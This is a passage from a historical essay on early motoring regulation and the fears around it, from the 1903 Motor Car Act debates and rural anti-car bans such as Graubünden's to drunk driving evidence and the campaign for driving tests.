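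Long agreed to a speed limit before the afternoon was over, on the condition that nobody should go to prison just for exceeding it. He still thought a limit would make some convictions harder, but he accepted that most of the House and the country disagreed with him.

The committee stage on 7 August showed how poor the evidence of speed could be. Hansard quotes a member who had just been involved in a case where a barrister swore that a car was doing 40 mph, a law student swore it was doing 20, and a policeman said only that it was going very fast. Several members wanted to forbid convictions unless someone had timed the car, but they lost by 140 votes to 45. The House instead required two witnesses, a rule the Attorney-General borrowed from Scotland, though one member objected that two people guessing were no better than one.

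Members also argued about traffic that a driver could not yet see. The Bill required drivers to allow for vehicles that "might be expected" on the road, because a court had ruled that they must think of side roads and lodge gates. One member called this absurd. Another asked what would happen when a farmer opened a gate to let his cattle across. Long agreed to add the word "reasonably" as a compromise.

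Camperdown's supporters were right that speed would kill at blind junctions and in narrow lanes, and Balfour of Burleigh, on the other side, was right that a car can be deadly below any sensible limit. None of them forecast how many people would die. One peer said the newspapers showed people being "daily killed and maimed", which probably overstated deaths in 1903 but would have greatly understated them by 1928, when nearly 17 people a day died on British roads. As warnings about speed, these speeches were *premature*, though much less so than the warnings of the 1870s.

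### Number plates

Number plates caused less disagreement. Without them, a motorist who hurt someone could drive away unidentified, and a faster car made escape easier. In the May debate the Marquess of Granby reported that the Chief Constable of Hampshire had received 30 or 40 complaints of serious damage by cars over Easter, and that the police had identified the drivers in only three or four cases. Balfour of Burleigh had heard similar reports from Scotland, where people hired cars to tour districts in which nobody knew them.

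Wemyss thought a number would be legible on the back of a car. One had passed him outside Parliament at what he took to be 30 mph, too fast for him to have read anything on the front or side, but he had noticed a low red box at the back. Ernest Soares, who led the opposition to the Bill in the Commons, doubted that anyone could read a number while struggling with a frightened horse, and Long replied that his own memory was good enough.

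The larger motoring clubs supported plates, and John Scott Montagu, an MP and motorist, had introduced a Bill for them the year before. Their practical reason was that ministers treated plates as a condition for allowing higher speeds, since a driver the police could trace needed less restraint in advance.

One motorist forecast that number plates would stop 90% of motoring offences, because a driver would expect a policeman at his door within 48 hours. He was wrong about speeding. Drivers kept breaking the limit in large numbers after they had plates, and by the 1920s few took the limit seriously. His forecast can't be checked for drivers who fled after an accident, because there is no good count from before plates.

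The best-known story of a fleeing motorist turned out to be false. Camperdown had told the Lords that a young lady's horse was frightened by a car near Sutton and threw her into a ditch, and that the driver went on. Wemyss repeated the story and wanted the Home Office to offer a reward. Hansard records that Camperdown withdrew the story on 24 July. A local councillor, himself a motorist, had made inquiries, and the lady's sister said that a haymaking machine had frightened the horse and no car had been involved. Eleven days later, a motorist repeated the correction in the Commons but mistakenly called the machine a threshing machine.

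### What the 1903 Act settled

The Commons compromised on a speed limit of 20 mph, which the Lords had rejected three weeks earlier. Taranaki Daily News' *Motor Legislation* (1903) reported the compromise in New Zealand, from a cable of 8 August. The Bill became law on 14 August and took effect on 1 January 1904.

The *Motor Car Act 1903* made it an offence to drive recklessly, negligently or at a speed dangerous to the public, even within the speed limit. Every vehicle had to carry a number, and the owner paid the county or borough council £1 for a car's number or five shillings for a motorcycle's. Drivers also needed a licence, which cost five shillings a year. The minimum age was 17 for cars and 14 for motorcycles. The council had to license any eligible applicant who paid, without a test of skill, although Long had promised one. After an accident, a driver had to stop and, if asked, give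 his name and address.

Section 9 set the speed limit. The Local Government Board could also set a limit of 10 mph in particular places if the local authority applied for one, according to a parliamentary answer of July 1904 in Hansard. Solicitors Journal gives the maximum fines for speeding as £10 for a first offence, £20 for a second and £50 after that.

Soares had complained that rich motorists laughed at a £5 fine because they spent more than that on dinner. Another member had described a man on £2 a week who had to pay £5 for riding his motor-bicycle too fast. The new fines could ruin a man on that wage but were still bearable for the rich, which is presumably why Parliament also let courts suspend a repeat offender's licence.

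Two other proposals failed. Lamington wanted cars painted according to their speed. The physicist Lord Kelvin suggested limiting engine power, but the Board's expert persuaded him that this was impossible.

Camperdown also warned that powerful lamps lit the whole width of the road and blinded anyone coming the other way. Balfour of Burleigh agreed that this was a problem, but said that a car, unlike a horse, gives no sign of an obstacle ahead, so a driver needed a strong light and would have to go more slowly at night. Camperdown was right about the glare, and drivers still dip their headlights to avoid blinding others.

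### Medical fears about speed

Accounts of the foolish fears of early motoring sometimes include a medical claim from 1904 that the human brain could not cope with the speed of a car. The claim's source and wording are unconfirmed, and whether it was foolish depends on the wording.

If the writer meant that high speed would harm the brain, or that nobody could steer at 60 mph, this was a *false alarm*. Express trains had carried passengers at such speeds for decades, and racing drivers had already steered cars faster. But the writer may have meant that the brain needs time to notice a danger and react. In that case the warning would be *accurate* about one cause of crashes, because a driver who takes a second and a half to reach for the brake travels 44 feet in that time at 20 mph and 132 feet at 60.

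The Commons had heard a different medical fear in August 1903. The Irish member who watched Londoners scatter said he hoped never to see every workman riding to his job on a motor-bicycle. If people spent their lives being shaken about on such machines, he said, the country would soon have "the worst physique in the whole world". Motor vehicles did make people less fit, but mainly because people stopped walking. His prediction was *misdirected* because he blamed the shaking.

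### The Royal Commission and the end of the 20 mph limit

The 1903 Act was due to expire after three years, and a Royal Commission reviewed it in 1905 and 1906. A majority of the commissioners recommended abolishing the general 20 mph limit and relying on the law against dangerous driving, which was close to Long's original proposal. They also worried that some police forces were using speed traps on country roads to raise money. Balfour of Burleigh had made a similar prediction, that the police would end up in the wrong places.

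No government acted on the speed recommendation for 24 years. Ministers instead renewed the 1903 Act each year. The most likely reason is that renewal was easy, while abolishing the speed limit would have reopened a quarrel in which Long had already lost to his own backbenchers. Hostility to cars had eased by 1909, when Lord Willoughby de Broke, one of the 14 peers who had voted for Camperdown's limit, told the Lords that the extreme anti-motor spirit had probably disappeared, according to Hansard. But ministers still had little to gain from telling country voters that drivers could now go as fast as they liked.

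The Road Traffic Act of 1930 removed the speed limit for ordinary cars (those with pneumatic tyres and seats for no more than seven passengers). Buses and heavy cars got a limit of 30 mph. In 1934 Parliament voted to bring back a speed limit for cars in towns. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) reported the Commons' final vote on a Bill with a general limit of 30 mph. The limit applied in built-up areas from March 1935.

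These two changes look like a ready-made test of the argument of 1903. The government's yearly count of road deaths in Great Britain runs as follows:

| Year | Deaths | Limit for ordinary cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 6,138 | 20 mph |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 20 mph for most or all of the year |
| 1931 | 6,691 | None |
| 1932 | 6,667 | None |
| 1933 | 7,202 | None |
| 1934 | 7,343 | None |
| 1935 | 6,502 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |

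Deaths fell by 8% in the first year without a speed limit and by 11% in the year when a limit came back. Someone could therefore argue for or against speed limits by citing only one of these falls.

The first fall in deaths is weak evidence about the effect of speed limits. So many drivers had ignored the old limit that removing it may hardly have changed their speed. The 1930 Act also made drivers insure against injuring other people and strengthened the law on dangerous and careless driving, and the economic slump was slowing the growth of traffic. By 1934 deaths had passed the 1930 figure.

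The second fall is better evidence. Deaths dropped while the number of vehicles was rising, and they stayed below 6,700 a year until the blackout of 1939. But the 1934 Act also introduced driving tests for new drivers, and towns were adding pedestrian crossings in the same months. Without separate figures for built-up and open roads, the national total can't show how much of the fall came from the limit. Britain also had no yearly estimate of miles driven, so Lamington's objection to plain counts still applied more than thirty years later.

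The figures give some support to a speed limit in towns but almost no evidence about the open road. Parliament reached a similar position in 1934, with a fixed limit in built-up areas and a law against dangerous driving everywhere. Burdett-Coutts had argued in 1903 that a fixed limit and such a law could work together, although he wanted the limit on country roads as well.

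## Horses, dust and the bans on cars in the countryside

In the first years of the twentieth century, country people complained that cars went too fast, made horses bolt, covered crops and houses with dust, and broke up roads that local people had to mend. They resented this more because the drivers were mostly rich strangers. A few places banned cars altogether, and the Swiss canton of Graubünden kept its ban for 25 years.

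### Horses

MPs had argued in 1865 over whether horses would get used to traction engines. The question arose again with cars because they came faster and gave less warning. In May 1904 a newspaper in Brattleboro, Vermont, complained of cars speeding down a local road at 20 mph, according to iBrattleboro's *Excessive Speed of Automobiles in Brattleboro, 1904*. Several men there owned horses that had not feared cars until sudden encounters frightened them so badly that they became hard to control whenever a car appeared. A calm horse could evidently become fearful, so the danger depended on the drivers as well as the horses.

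Some travellers took precautions. Wilhelm Röntgen, the discoverer of X-rays, travelled to his Alpine holidays by private carriage. Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, quotes a letter of August 1905 in which he asked whether the horses were still afraid of cars, since there was now so much traffic that it would be foolish to travel with horses that were.

Many motorists blamed the horse. According to Farm and Dairy, one suggested in a letter to an American newspaper that any horse that could not face a car should be put down. A farmer replied bitterly that "auto fiends" could leave death at every turn while he was expected to break his horse's neck. In 1904 a German motoring journal insisted that horses and wagons caused more accidents than cars. That was probably true, but the journal compared total accidents rather than accident rates, as a motorist had done in the Commons the year before.

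Joseph Battell, a rich horse breeder and legislator in Vermont, said horses and cars could not both use the roads "with safety and comfort". VTDigger's *Then again early motor vehicles in Vermont made unfortunate history* (2022) describes how he tried to ban cars from the road past his inn and, when his bill failed, put up barriers and scattered debris there. The state had 373 cars in 1906. Battell was right that horses and cars mixed badly, but horses later left the roads, so frightened horses count as a *temporary hazard* for cars, as they did for traction engines.

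### Dust and broken roads

Most country roads were macadam, layers of broken stone held together by finer material and water. The tyres of fast cars pulled the fine material out as dust, and iron-tyred carts then broke up the loose stones.

In July 1905 the government confirmed that the Royal Commission on Motor Cars could consider the dust that roadside cottagers had to live with (Hansard). By the next summer MPs were raising the subject of dust every week or two. On 15 May 1906 the member for Knutsford passed on complaints from Cheshire farmers, and John Burns, the President of the Local Government Board, agreed that the dust was a "vexatious and damaging nuisance" (Hansard). A rural council in Devon had resolved that dust was damaging crops and that clouds of it made the roads dangerous for other traffic (Hansard's *Damage to crops by dust from motor*). Another member asked about crops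 along the road from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast (Hansard, 27 June), and Colonel Warde called the dust a danger to health (Hansard, 4 July). The Wanganui Herald's *Motor Cars and Dust* (1906) mentions letters to the press about roadside houses that had lost much of their value.

Burns told them all that he had sent the complaints to the Royal Commission. An MP named Herbert wanted a new tax on cars to repay councils for watering the roads, but the Chancellor, H. H. Asquith, put him off until the Commission had reported (Hansard, 21 May). Four days later, the member for Reigate asked for a tax that would also compensate farmers and householders (Hansard, 25 May).

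The Commission reported in July and blamed bad roads for much of the dust. Cunnane, in *Royal conclusions*, quotes its finding that a well-rolled road of hard stone on a good foundation made far less dust than one of soft local stone filled in with road scrapings. The Commission recommended spending car taxes on better roads, The Spectator reported that week. But the commissioners did not know what to put on the surface. They thought trials of tar and other treatments had not yet given satisfactory results, according to *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars* (1906), an article in the New Zealand magazine *Progress*. They noted that the number of cars had risen from 51,000 to 88,600 in sixteen months.

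Road engineers settled on tar within about two years. In 1907 Dryland, the county surveyor of Wiltshire, described an immense increase in its use. Tar is waterproof, so it kept the fine material in the road from washing away as mud in winter and blowing away as dust in summer. By 1908 Commercial Motor's *To reduce road wear* described tar as a certain remedy for both. That year Hooley, the president of an association of municipal and county engineers, told colleagues that the whole civilised world had been "crying out" for an end to dust. An international road congress in Paris then approved of tar almost unanimously, according to The Gisborne Times' *The Dust Nuisance* (1909).

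Paying for the tar took longer. In 1907 rural district councils wanted to help, but it was unclear whether they could legally spend money on main roads, which the counties maintained (Hansard, 12 August). In 1909 the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, made motorists pay. Cunnane gives the annual duty as two guineas for the least powerful cars and forty for the most powerful, with a tax of threepence on each gallon of petrol. A new Road Board spent over 90% of the money on improving roads, which solved the dust problem, according to Grace's Guide's *Road Board*. Critics complained that the board was neglecting new roads.

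Tarring the roads took years. In Surrey, tarring the nearly four miles of the Portsmouth road between Cobham and Ripley by hand took three weeks, and a machine that could do it in three days was still a novelty in 1921 (Commercial Motor). A Commercial Motor retrospective explains that by 1926 engineers preferred bitumen, partly because tar splashed cars' paintwork.

Dust was therefore a *temporary hazard* too, but it ended for a different reason. Horses would have left the roads whether or not anyone had complained about them, but without action dust would probably have got worse, because the number of motor vehicles more than tripled between 1906 and 1912. Someone who had predicted in 1906 that dust would soon make roadside farms unworkable could reasonably say that the prediction failed because people heeded the warning. The government and the councils tarred roads after the complaints,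 and tar plainly stops dust.

Ladd's *Autophobia* (2008), a history of hostility to cars, quotes a British road-building handbook of 1909 that wrongly blamed the country's high infant mortality largely on dust. Most of the deaths were from infections that tarring the streets would not have prevented.

The complaints about broken roads were accurate for heavy vehicles. A witness for the county councils told the Commission about a haulier whose vehicles had narrow iron tyres and made 22 journeys a day between Blackburn and Preston. In three months they did £9,000 of damage to six miles of road, and the council could not recover the money. The haulier was E. Shrapnell-Smith, who by 1906 was editing Commercial Motor and reported on the Commission for it. According to Cunnane, he replied that a properly built road would have survived, and that the £9,000 had been well spent because the road was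 now one of the best in Lancashire. The Commission thought some witnesses had blamed motor lorries for damage that traction engines had done.

### Rich strangers

In 1900 almost every car owner was wealthy, and many employed chauffeurs. Ladd collects examples of how country people resisted cars. Boys in Germany and Switzerland threw stones. Between 1904 and 1906, farmers around Rochester, Minnesota, ploughed up roads. In 1909, farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across roads and trapped thirteen cars. In 1913 someone strung a wire across a road outside Berlin, and it beheaded a couple driving home.

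A writer in Harper's Weekly warned in May 1902 that careless motorists might soon face "an overwhelming torrent of wrath". The passage, reprinted in American Heritage's *Too Late Now* (2025), mentions a reader who offered, presumably as a joke, $1,000 towards a troop of riflemen to shoot drivers from street corners. The writer was right about the anger and its cause but overestimated its scale, at least in the United States.

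Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said in 1906 that nothing had "spread socialistic feeling in this country more than the use of automobiles". He thought country people saw in them the arrogance of wealth. *'Frankenstein monster out of control'*, by Trapeznik and Gee, describes the same worry in New Zealand. On 8 December 1906 an editorial in the Saturday Evening Post agreed that poor people hated motorists but concluded that "the only way out seems to be more motors". It predicted that the hatred would suddenly vanish once everyone who had been able to buy a bicycle could buy some kind of motor vehicle. The Post's *Learning to Love the Car* reprints the editorial as a forecast that came true.

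The magazine has every reason to remember its successes, but this forecast was accurate. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and Ladd dates the end of serious tension between American farmers and motorists to the 1910s. By 1929 the United States had more than twenty motor vehicles for every hundred people, while Britain and France had four or five. Few European farmers could afford a car before the middle of the century, and hostility lasted much longer there, as one would expect from the editorial's reasoning.

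Wilson deserves only some of the mockery he has often received from later writers. The resentment he described was real, and it was a *temporary hazard*. His claim about socialism was *misdirected*. Eugene Debs, the Socialist candidate for president, won about 3% of the vote in both 1904 and 1908, when cars were still a luxury for the rich. His share doubled to 6% in 1912, when ordinary farmers were starting to buy cars. Socialism was growing, but probably for reasons other than resentment of cars.

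Neither Wilson nor the Post was predicting how dangerous cars would be. American road deaths rose about fifteenfold between 1909 and 1923 while rural hostility to cars faded, so anger at motorists was a poor guide to how many people they were killing.

### American flag laws and a long-lived joke

Some American states passed laws like Britain's. An 1894 Vermont law required anyone in charge of a steam-powered vehicle to have a person "of mature age" walk at least an eighth of a mile (220 yards) ahead, with a red light at night. That was nearly four times the distance in the British Act of 1865. The law may never have applied to a car in Vermont, because the first one did not arrive until 1898, according to VTDigger, and accounts differ on whether the state repealed the law in 1896 or kept it for several more years.

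Wisconsin's *An Act to regulate the propelling of steam engines on highways* (1895) applied only at night. It required someone to walk 110 to 165 yards ahead of an engine with a "good, clean, red lantern, well lighted". The engine had to stop when this person signalled, and its crew had to help any horses past. The United States had four cars that year. Both laws were sensible rules for steam engines on roads full of horses, and neither is evidence of panic about cars. Ladd also mentions an Iowa rule that motorists telephone ahead to warn towns they were coming, but without the text of the law, this is best treated as unconfirmed.

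The most famous American rule is fake. Jalopnik's *This Governor Vetoed America's Worst Automotive Law* says the Pennsylvania legislature voted unanimously in 1896 to make any driver who met livestock stop, take the car apart and hide the pieces behind bushes, and that Governor Daniel Hastings vetoed the bill. The article gives no source. The state constitution, quoted in 50 Constitutions' *Biennial meetings; special sessions*, had the legislature meet only every second year unless the governor called it, and *List of Pennsylvania state legislatures* lists the 1895–96 legislature as sitting in 1895. A vote in 1896 would therefore have required a special session.

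The bill closely resembles *Rules of the Road*, a joke list printed in an old Utah newspaper and supposedly adopted by a "Farmers' Anti-Automobile Society". Under rule 8, if a horse refuses to pass, the motorist must dismantle the machine and "conceal the parts in the grass". Cars must be green in spring and white in winter so that they blend into the landscape. The speed limit is secret, and drivers are fined $10 for every mile over it.

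Mays (2018), in *Rules of the Road*, traces versions of the joke back to September 1908, in a piece set in Michigan. The Wisconsin Motorist (1910) printed a motorcycle version from "the Harley-Davidson people", and a Kansas paper, the Latham Mirror, ran the original as *Rules of the Road* (1913). Sometime between 1915 and 1924, a chiropodist in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, put the rules on an advertising card, which is probably how the joke became associated with the state. *Early (and Absurd) Pennsylvania Automobile Laws*, from a local history society, treats the rules as real demands by a group founded around 1910, although they were in print by 1908.

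The joke mocked farmers, and people selling motor vehicles helped spread it. Readers who now mistake it for a real demand are judging the car's critics by a parody.

Kansas, however, did pass a joke into law. *The Law of Automobiles* (Huddy, 1909) quotes a clause in the state's laws of 1903 that protects the right of any "political chauffeur" to drive an "automobilious band-wagon" at any speed, provided that ten to twenty ropes trail behind it. Under the clause, the ropes were meant to give people who had escaped with their political lives another chance to be dragged to death.

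### Graubünden

On 17 August 1900, the government of Graubünden (also called Grisons), Switzerland's largest canton and one of its most sparsely populated, banned cars from every road. According to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920*, a judgment on whether the ban was constitutional, the government acted because cars had already endangered mail coaches and other carriages, and it feared that more such cases could end in catastrophe. A horse that bolted on a narrow mountain road could take the carriage over the edge.

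Voters had other reasons too. Villages had to maintain much of the road network, and a small number of taxpayers feared the cost of making it fit for cars. The historian Simon Bundi explains in *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025) that the canton had just spent heavily on the Rhaetian Railway and did not want competition for it. Hauliers feared for their livelihoods, and many resorts thought their guests came for the quiet. Campaigners also appealed to class, asking the people of Graubünden in one leaflet whether they wanted to slave for those who roared past them in cars with haughty contempt.

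The canton's men voted on cars again and again (women had no vote). These are some of the main ballots:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1907 | Open some roads for a fee | Rejected |
| March 1911 | Total ban, with no permits | Approved |
| March 1920 | Limited use under strict rules | Rejected, 14,644 to 6,754 |
| March 1921 | Use by doctors, fire brigades and some others | Approved |
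| June 1923 | Open some roads on trial | Approved |
| June 1925 | End the ban | Approved with 52% |

The canton eased its ban before 1925, although popular accounts often say that voters refused every relaxation until then. Swiss Spectator records the exceptions of 1921, and the trial of 1923 ran until the end of 1924, when the full ban returned. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* counts ten ballots, with nine refusals, while Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*, on an exhibition that Bundi curated, counts only seven ballots.

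The ban was never quite total, since federal law exempted army vehicles. In 1918, with horses and supplies scarce, the federal government let the canton issue permits for carrying food and fuel, and the canton permitted 22 vehicles. A year later the post office, also outside the canton's control, started a bus service between Reichenau and Flims. For many residents, the bus was the first motor vehicle they had used.

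After the vote of 1920 the canton cancelled the wartime permits, and several residents went to court. They argued that no other canton, and no civilised country, still banned cars completely, and that army vehicles and post buses had shown the mountain roads were suitable for cars. They also said that horses and dust were no worse a problem than elsewhere, and that speed limits or Sunday closures could deal with both. The court considered only whether the canton had serious public reasons for the ban or was acting on mood and dislike of novelty, and did not decide whether the ban was necessary. The judges found that dust, fumes and danger to other road users were serious reasons, especially in the mountains and while the law did not hold drivers strictly accountable for the harm they caused. They left it to the canton to weigh these reasons against the benefits of cars.

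By 1925, voters had seen the benefits of motor vehicles. Buses shortened journeys, doctors wanted cars to reach remote valleys, and resorts had begun to worry about losing guests. Opponents suspected the government had chosen a June date because many farmers would be up in the pastures and unable to vote.

There seem to be no figures for how many lives the ban saved, but it cannot have saved very many. The canton had 136 registered cars at the end of 1925. In 1904, American motor vehicles killed about 3 people for every 1,000 vehicles on the road. At that rate, 136 cars would have killed one person every two or three years. Mountain roads were more dangerous and visitors would have brought more cars, but even ten times as many cars would have killed about four people a year at the same rate. The ban probably did little harm as well, since few residents could have afforded a car. It mainly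 hurt the sick, anyone who needed goods moved quickly and, towards the end, the resorts.

The ban also had little lasting effect on car ownership. The number of vehicles rose tenfold in six years, and the canton now has about 126,000 cars for some 200,000 people, more per head than the Swiss average. Opponents had warned that dust, noise and stench would fill the valleys. They were right about the noise and fumes, although these became widespread only with mass tourism, and villages now rely on bypasses to escape the traffic. The dust and the bolting horses were temporary hazards. Opponents were also right to worry about road costs, and that worry eased only when the federal government began paying for Alpine roads in the 1930s.

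### Prince Edward Island and the trouble with a local ban

Prince Edward Island, Canada's smallest province, banned cars in 1908 after they frightened horses and their owners. It had at least five cars in 1907. Statistics Canada lists 3,033 in the other eight provinces that year. Newspapers elsewhere were incredulous, but Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asks whether the law was a logical response to conditions on the island. The law did make sense for horse traffic, at least for a while. Some car owners drove anyway. In 1913 the province allowed cars on three days a week, which left farmers four days to take a nervous horse to town, and by 1918 it allowed them on all roads every day.

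In principle, the effect of Graubünden's ban could be measured by comparing the canton with those that allowed cars. If bolting horses killed many people in those cantons and few in Graubünden, the government's fear of catastrophe was justified. The comparison would need accident counts from both sides of the border and would have to allow for Graubünden's steeper roads and smaller population. The residents who sued in 1920 made a cruder version of it when they pointed to other mountain cantons. Uri, for example, had banned cars from its Alpine roads in 1901, opened the Gotthard pass for a few hours a day in 1906 and lifted that restriction in 1917.

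Such a comparison can only test for harms that appear quickly and stay local. People in a canton with almost no cars could not have learned what happens when most families own one, and the ban did not reduce carbon dioxide from cars elsewhere.

The end of a local ban is also weak evidence that the fears behind it were foolish. Graubünden's resorts turned against the ban partly because tourists with cars could go to the next canton, which they could have done however dangerous cars were. Graubünden also lost less by waiting because places that allowed cars were working out how to build motor roads and reliable buses. If every canton and country had banned cars in 1900, as Graubünden did, Graubünden's voters would have had no post buses to judge by in 1925.

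## Drunk and untested drivers

Graubünden kept every motorist off its roads. Critics in Britain and the United States also proposed a narrower ban that would apply to people who were drunk or had never learned to drive.

### The steady old horse

Ernest Soares, the Motor Car Bill's chief opponent in the Commons, raised the subject of drink on 4 August 1903. He argued that two brains are at work when a man drives a horse, and that in a difficulty the horse's is often the better one, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1903). A man who stopped for a glass at several inns could rely on his "steady old horse" to get him home, he said, but a motorist who did the same would be much more dangerous. By this reasoning, drunk drivers could kill more people even if drinking habits stayed the same.

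In 1904 the Quarterly Journal of Inebriety, an American medical journal about alcoholism, published an editorial prompted by a letter about 25 fatal crashes of "automobile wagons". The crashes killed 23 of the people on board and injured 14, and 19 of the drivers had drunk alcohol in the hour before. The correspondent thought a drinker was more dangerous in charge of such a wagon than of a locomotive, and railway staff had been banned from drinking on duty since 1843. Richard Blomberg and colleagues, in a 2005 study quoted by Drug Policy Facts, call the editorial the first discussion of drink and car crashes in an American scientific journal.

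Nineteen out of 25 is 76%, but the sample was tiny. Even if the crashes had been selected at random, the true share could have been from about 55% to 90%. They probably weren't random, since someone chose them for submission to a journal about alcoholism. More seriously, the figures don't include drivers who had a drink and got home safely. If one driver in ten on the road had recently been drinking, 19 out of 25 would mean that drink multiplied the odds of a fatal crash nearly thirtyfold, but only about threefold if half of them had.

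### Drunk in charge

Britain had a law against drunk driving before it had cars. The Licensing Act of 1872 made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, a horse or a steam engine on the highway. In September 1897, George Smith, a London cab driver, ran his electric cab into a building in New Bond Street. He is usually named as the first motorist convicted of drunk driving, and he paid a fine of about a pound. In the United States, New Jersey banned driving while intoxicated in 1906 and New York in 1910.

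None of these laws defined drunkenness by a measurement. In December 1928 Lord Buckmaster, a former Lord Chancellor, told the Lords that drunkenness was "astonishingly difficult" to establish, and that a magistrate could do nothing about a driver who was under the influence of drink but not drunk. He complained that a man who had recently driven drunk down the Edgware Road was fined only £2, when firing a pistol down the same road would probably have meant six months in prison. Earl Russell replied that most London magistrates did sentence drunk drivers to a month in prison with hard labour, but the appeal courts almost always reduced the sentence to a fine of £5 or £10 (both speeches in Hansard, 1928).

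The next year a Royal Commission on Transport adopted Buckmaster's proposed definition, according to Commercial Motor's *Comments upon the Report of THE ROYAL COMMISSION*. A driver would be guilty if drink or drugs made him incapable of properly controlling the vehicle. Parliament put a similar test into the Road Traffic Act of 1930. The new test covered drivers who could still stand up straight, but courts had to rely on what a policeman or doctor had noticed.

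### Why the tables put drink last

In July 1926 The New Republic summarised nearly 3,000 accidents reported to the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the carmakers' trade association. Fast driving was the most common cause, followed by breaking the rules of the road, inattention, inexperience and confusion. Intoxication came last, with about a third as many accidents as speeding. Ten years later the magazine still did not count drunkenness among the major causes of road deaths. Time's *Transport Deadly Parallel* quotes The New Republic's reply to an angry Prohibitionist paper. The reply cited an insurance company's estimate that 3.1% of drivers in accidents in 1935 were under the influence of liquor, though the insurer had admitted that the statistics were incomplete and unreliable.

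There are several reasons to think these figures were too low. Police officers judged drunkenness by a driver's speech, smell and walk, so they missed impaired drivers who showed none of these signs, and the signs were little use when the driver had died. A table that listed only one cause for each accident could count a drunk driver who was speeding under speed instead of drunkenness. Until December 1933, Prohibition also gave Americans a reason to lie about drinking, though it may have reduced drunk driving too.

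Counting all accidents together also hid the effect of drinking on deaths. A New Zealand government report of 1939, preserved in Papers Past, found that about one accident in twenty was fatal overall, but one in eight was fatal when the driver had been drinking and one in six when he was definitely intoxicated. At those rates, if drink was a factor in 3% of all accidents, it was a factor in 7 to 10% of the fatal ones.

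Even doctors who warned drivers about alcohol could be lenient. One advised motorists not to drink when travelling alone and otherwise to drink only with meals, according to the Otago Daily Times' *DOCTOR'S ADVICE TO DRIVERS* (1937).

### Measuring the blood

In the 1920s the Swedish chemist Erik Widmark worked out how to measure alcohol in a few drops of blood, and American researchers later learned to estimate it from breath. These methods let researchers compare drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't. Richard Holcomb did so in Evanston, Illinois, in the late 1930s, and found alcohol in 47% of 270 drivers who had been in injury accidents, but in 12% of 1,750 drivers tested on the road.

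*Alcohol in the single vehicle fatal accident* (Haddon and Bradess, 1959) reports post-mortem tests of drivers killed in single-vehicle crashes in Westchester County, New York. About half had at least 0.15% alcohol in their blood, nearly twice the limit in most American states today, and another fifth had between 0.05% and 0.15%. Together, these groups made up roughly 70% of the drivers, close to the 1904 figure of 76%, although the similarity may be a coincidence.

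The most influential study took place in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1962 and 1963. Robert Borkenstein, who had invented the Breathalyzer, and his team tested nearly 6,000 drivers who had crashed. They compared them with about 7,600 others, whom they stopped at places where crashes had happened, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. This largely ruled out the possibility that drinkers crash more because they drive at night or on worse roads. The results, published in 1964, showed that a driver with 0.06% alcohol in the blood was about twice as likely to cause a crash as a sober one. At 0.10% the risk was six or seven times as high, and at 0.15% about 25 times.

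Drivers with only a trace of alcohol seemed slightly safer than sober ones, probably because people who drink regularly differ from those who don't in age and driving experience. When Blomberg's team repeated the study in California and Florida with better adjustment for such differences, the apparent benefit disappeared.

The warnings about drink were therefore accurate about the harm and its cause, and the 1904 editorial was roughly right about the scale for one kind of crash. Drink remains a major cause of road deaths. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 12,429 Americans died in 2023 in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, 30% of all road deaths. The British government estimates that about 260 people died that year in crashes where a driver was over the legal limit, 16% of road deaths there. Some of these crashes would have happened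 even if the driver had been sober.

Governments could ban drunk driving at once, but laws that set a measured alcohol limit took much longer. Norway introduced one in 1936, 32 years after the editorial, and Indiana became the first American state to do so in 1939. Britain waited until 1967, 64 years after Soares's speech. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that after the British law took effect, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when people drink most, fell by about two-thirds at first. The effect later faded, probably because drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone.

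### A shilling and no questions

The campaign for a driving test began slightly earlier. In October 1902 Reginald Lucas, an MP, asked for every driver to hold a certificate of efficiency, and the minister, Walter Long, foresaw "much difficulty" (Hansard (1902)). According to Hansard, Lord Lamington called the following April for a "stringent examination" like the one for engine drivers, in the same speech in which he asked for accident figures.

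The Lords debated driving tests on 21 July 1903, when the Earl of Rosslyn proposed letting councils refuse a licence to anyone with no practical knowledge of driving (Hansard, 1903). Lord Balfour of Burleigh, for the government, said that the country had no proper system for testing drivers and that no short test could show how someone would behave in an emergency. He saw no reason to think that incompetence had caused the accidents so far, and blamed drivers who took risks. When Lord Tweedmouth suggested that the police could examine drivers, the Earl of Wemyss asked who would teach the police.

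France already required drivers to hold a certificate, and both sides cited this as evidence. The Earl of Rosebery, a former Prime Minister, asked why England could not do the same. The Earl of Onslow answered that he had hired a certificated French chauffeur, who on his first day passed another car on the wrong side and threw an old lady out, and on his second drove into a ditch. Earl Spencer, who wanted a test, had already described how a car backed up three steps against his front door that morning.

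Rosebery thought the country would be dismayed to learn that 20,000 powerful machines might soon be on the roads, with no guarantee about their drivers except that each could pay a shilling. Rosslyn lost by 52 votes to 37. Two weeks later Soares told the Commons that a man whose gouty fingers could not work the brake would be able to get a licence under the Bill. Long then agreed to a test, but the final Act did not include one.

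### Viscount Cecil's Bill

Twenty-five years later Britain still had no driving test. In May 1928 the Minister of Transport, Wilfrid Ashley, said he knew of no evidence that many accidents came from a lack of ability that a test would reveal (Hansard (1928)). That autumn Viscount Cecil of Chelwood introduced a Bill that would have councils examine each driver's skill and fitness, according to Commercial Motor's *THE REGULATION OF ROAD VEHICLES* (1928). The Bill would also require insurance against injuring other people and a mechanical speed limiter on each car, and it would let highway authorities alter the road surface at dangerous places to slow drivers down.

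Cecil's best evidence for a driving test was that London taxi drivers had to pass one, and in one recent year taxis had killed fewer people than bicycles. But he admitted that taxis were also light and slow and had strong brakes, and that a reckless taxi driver risked losing his livelihood. He expected a test to help mainly by making drivers take their responsibility seriously.

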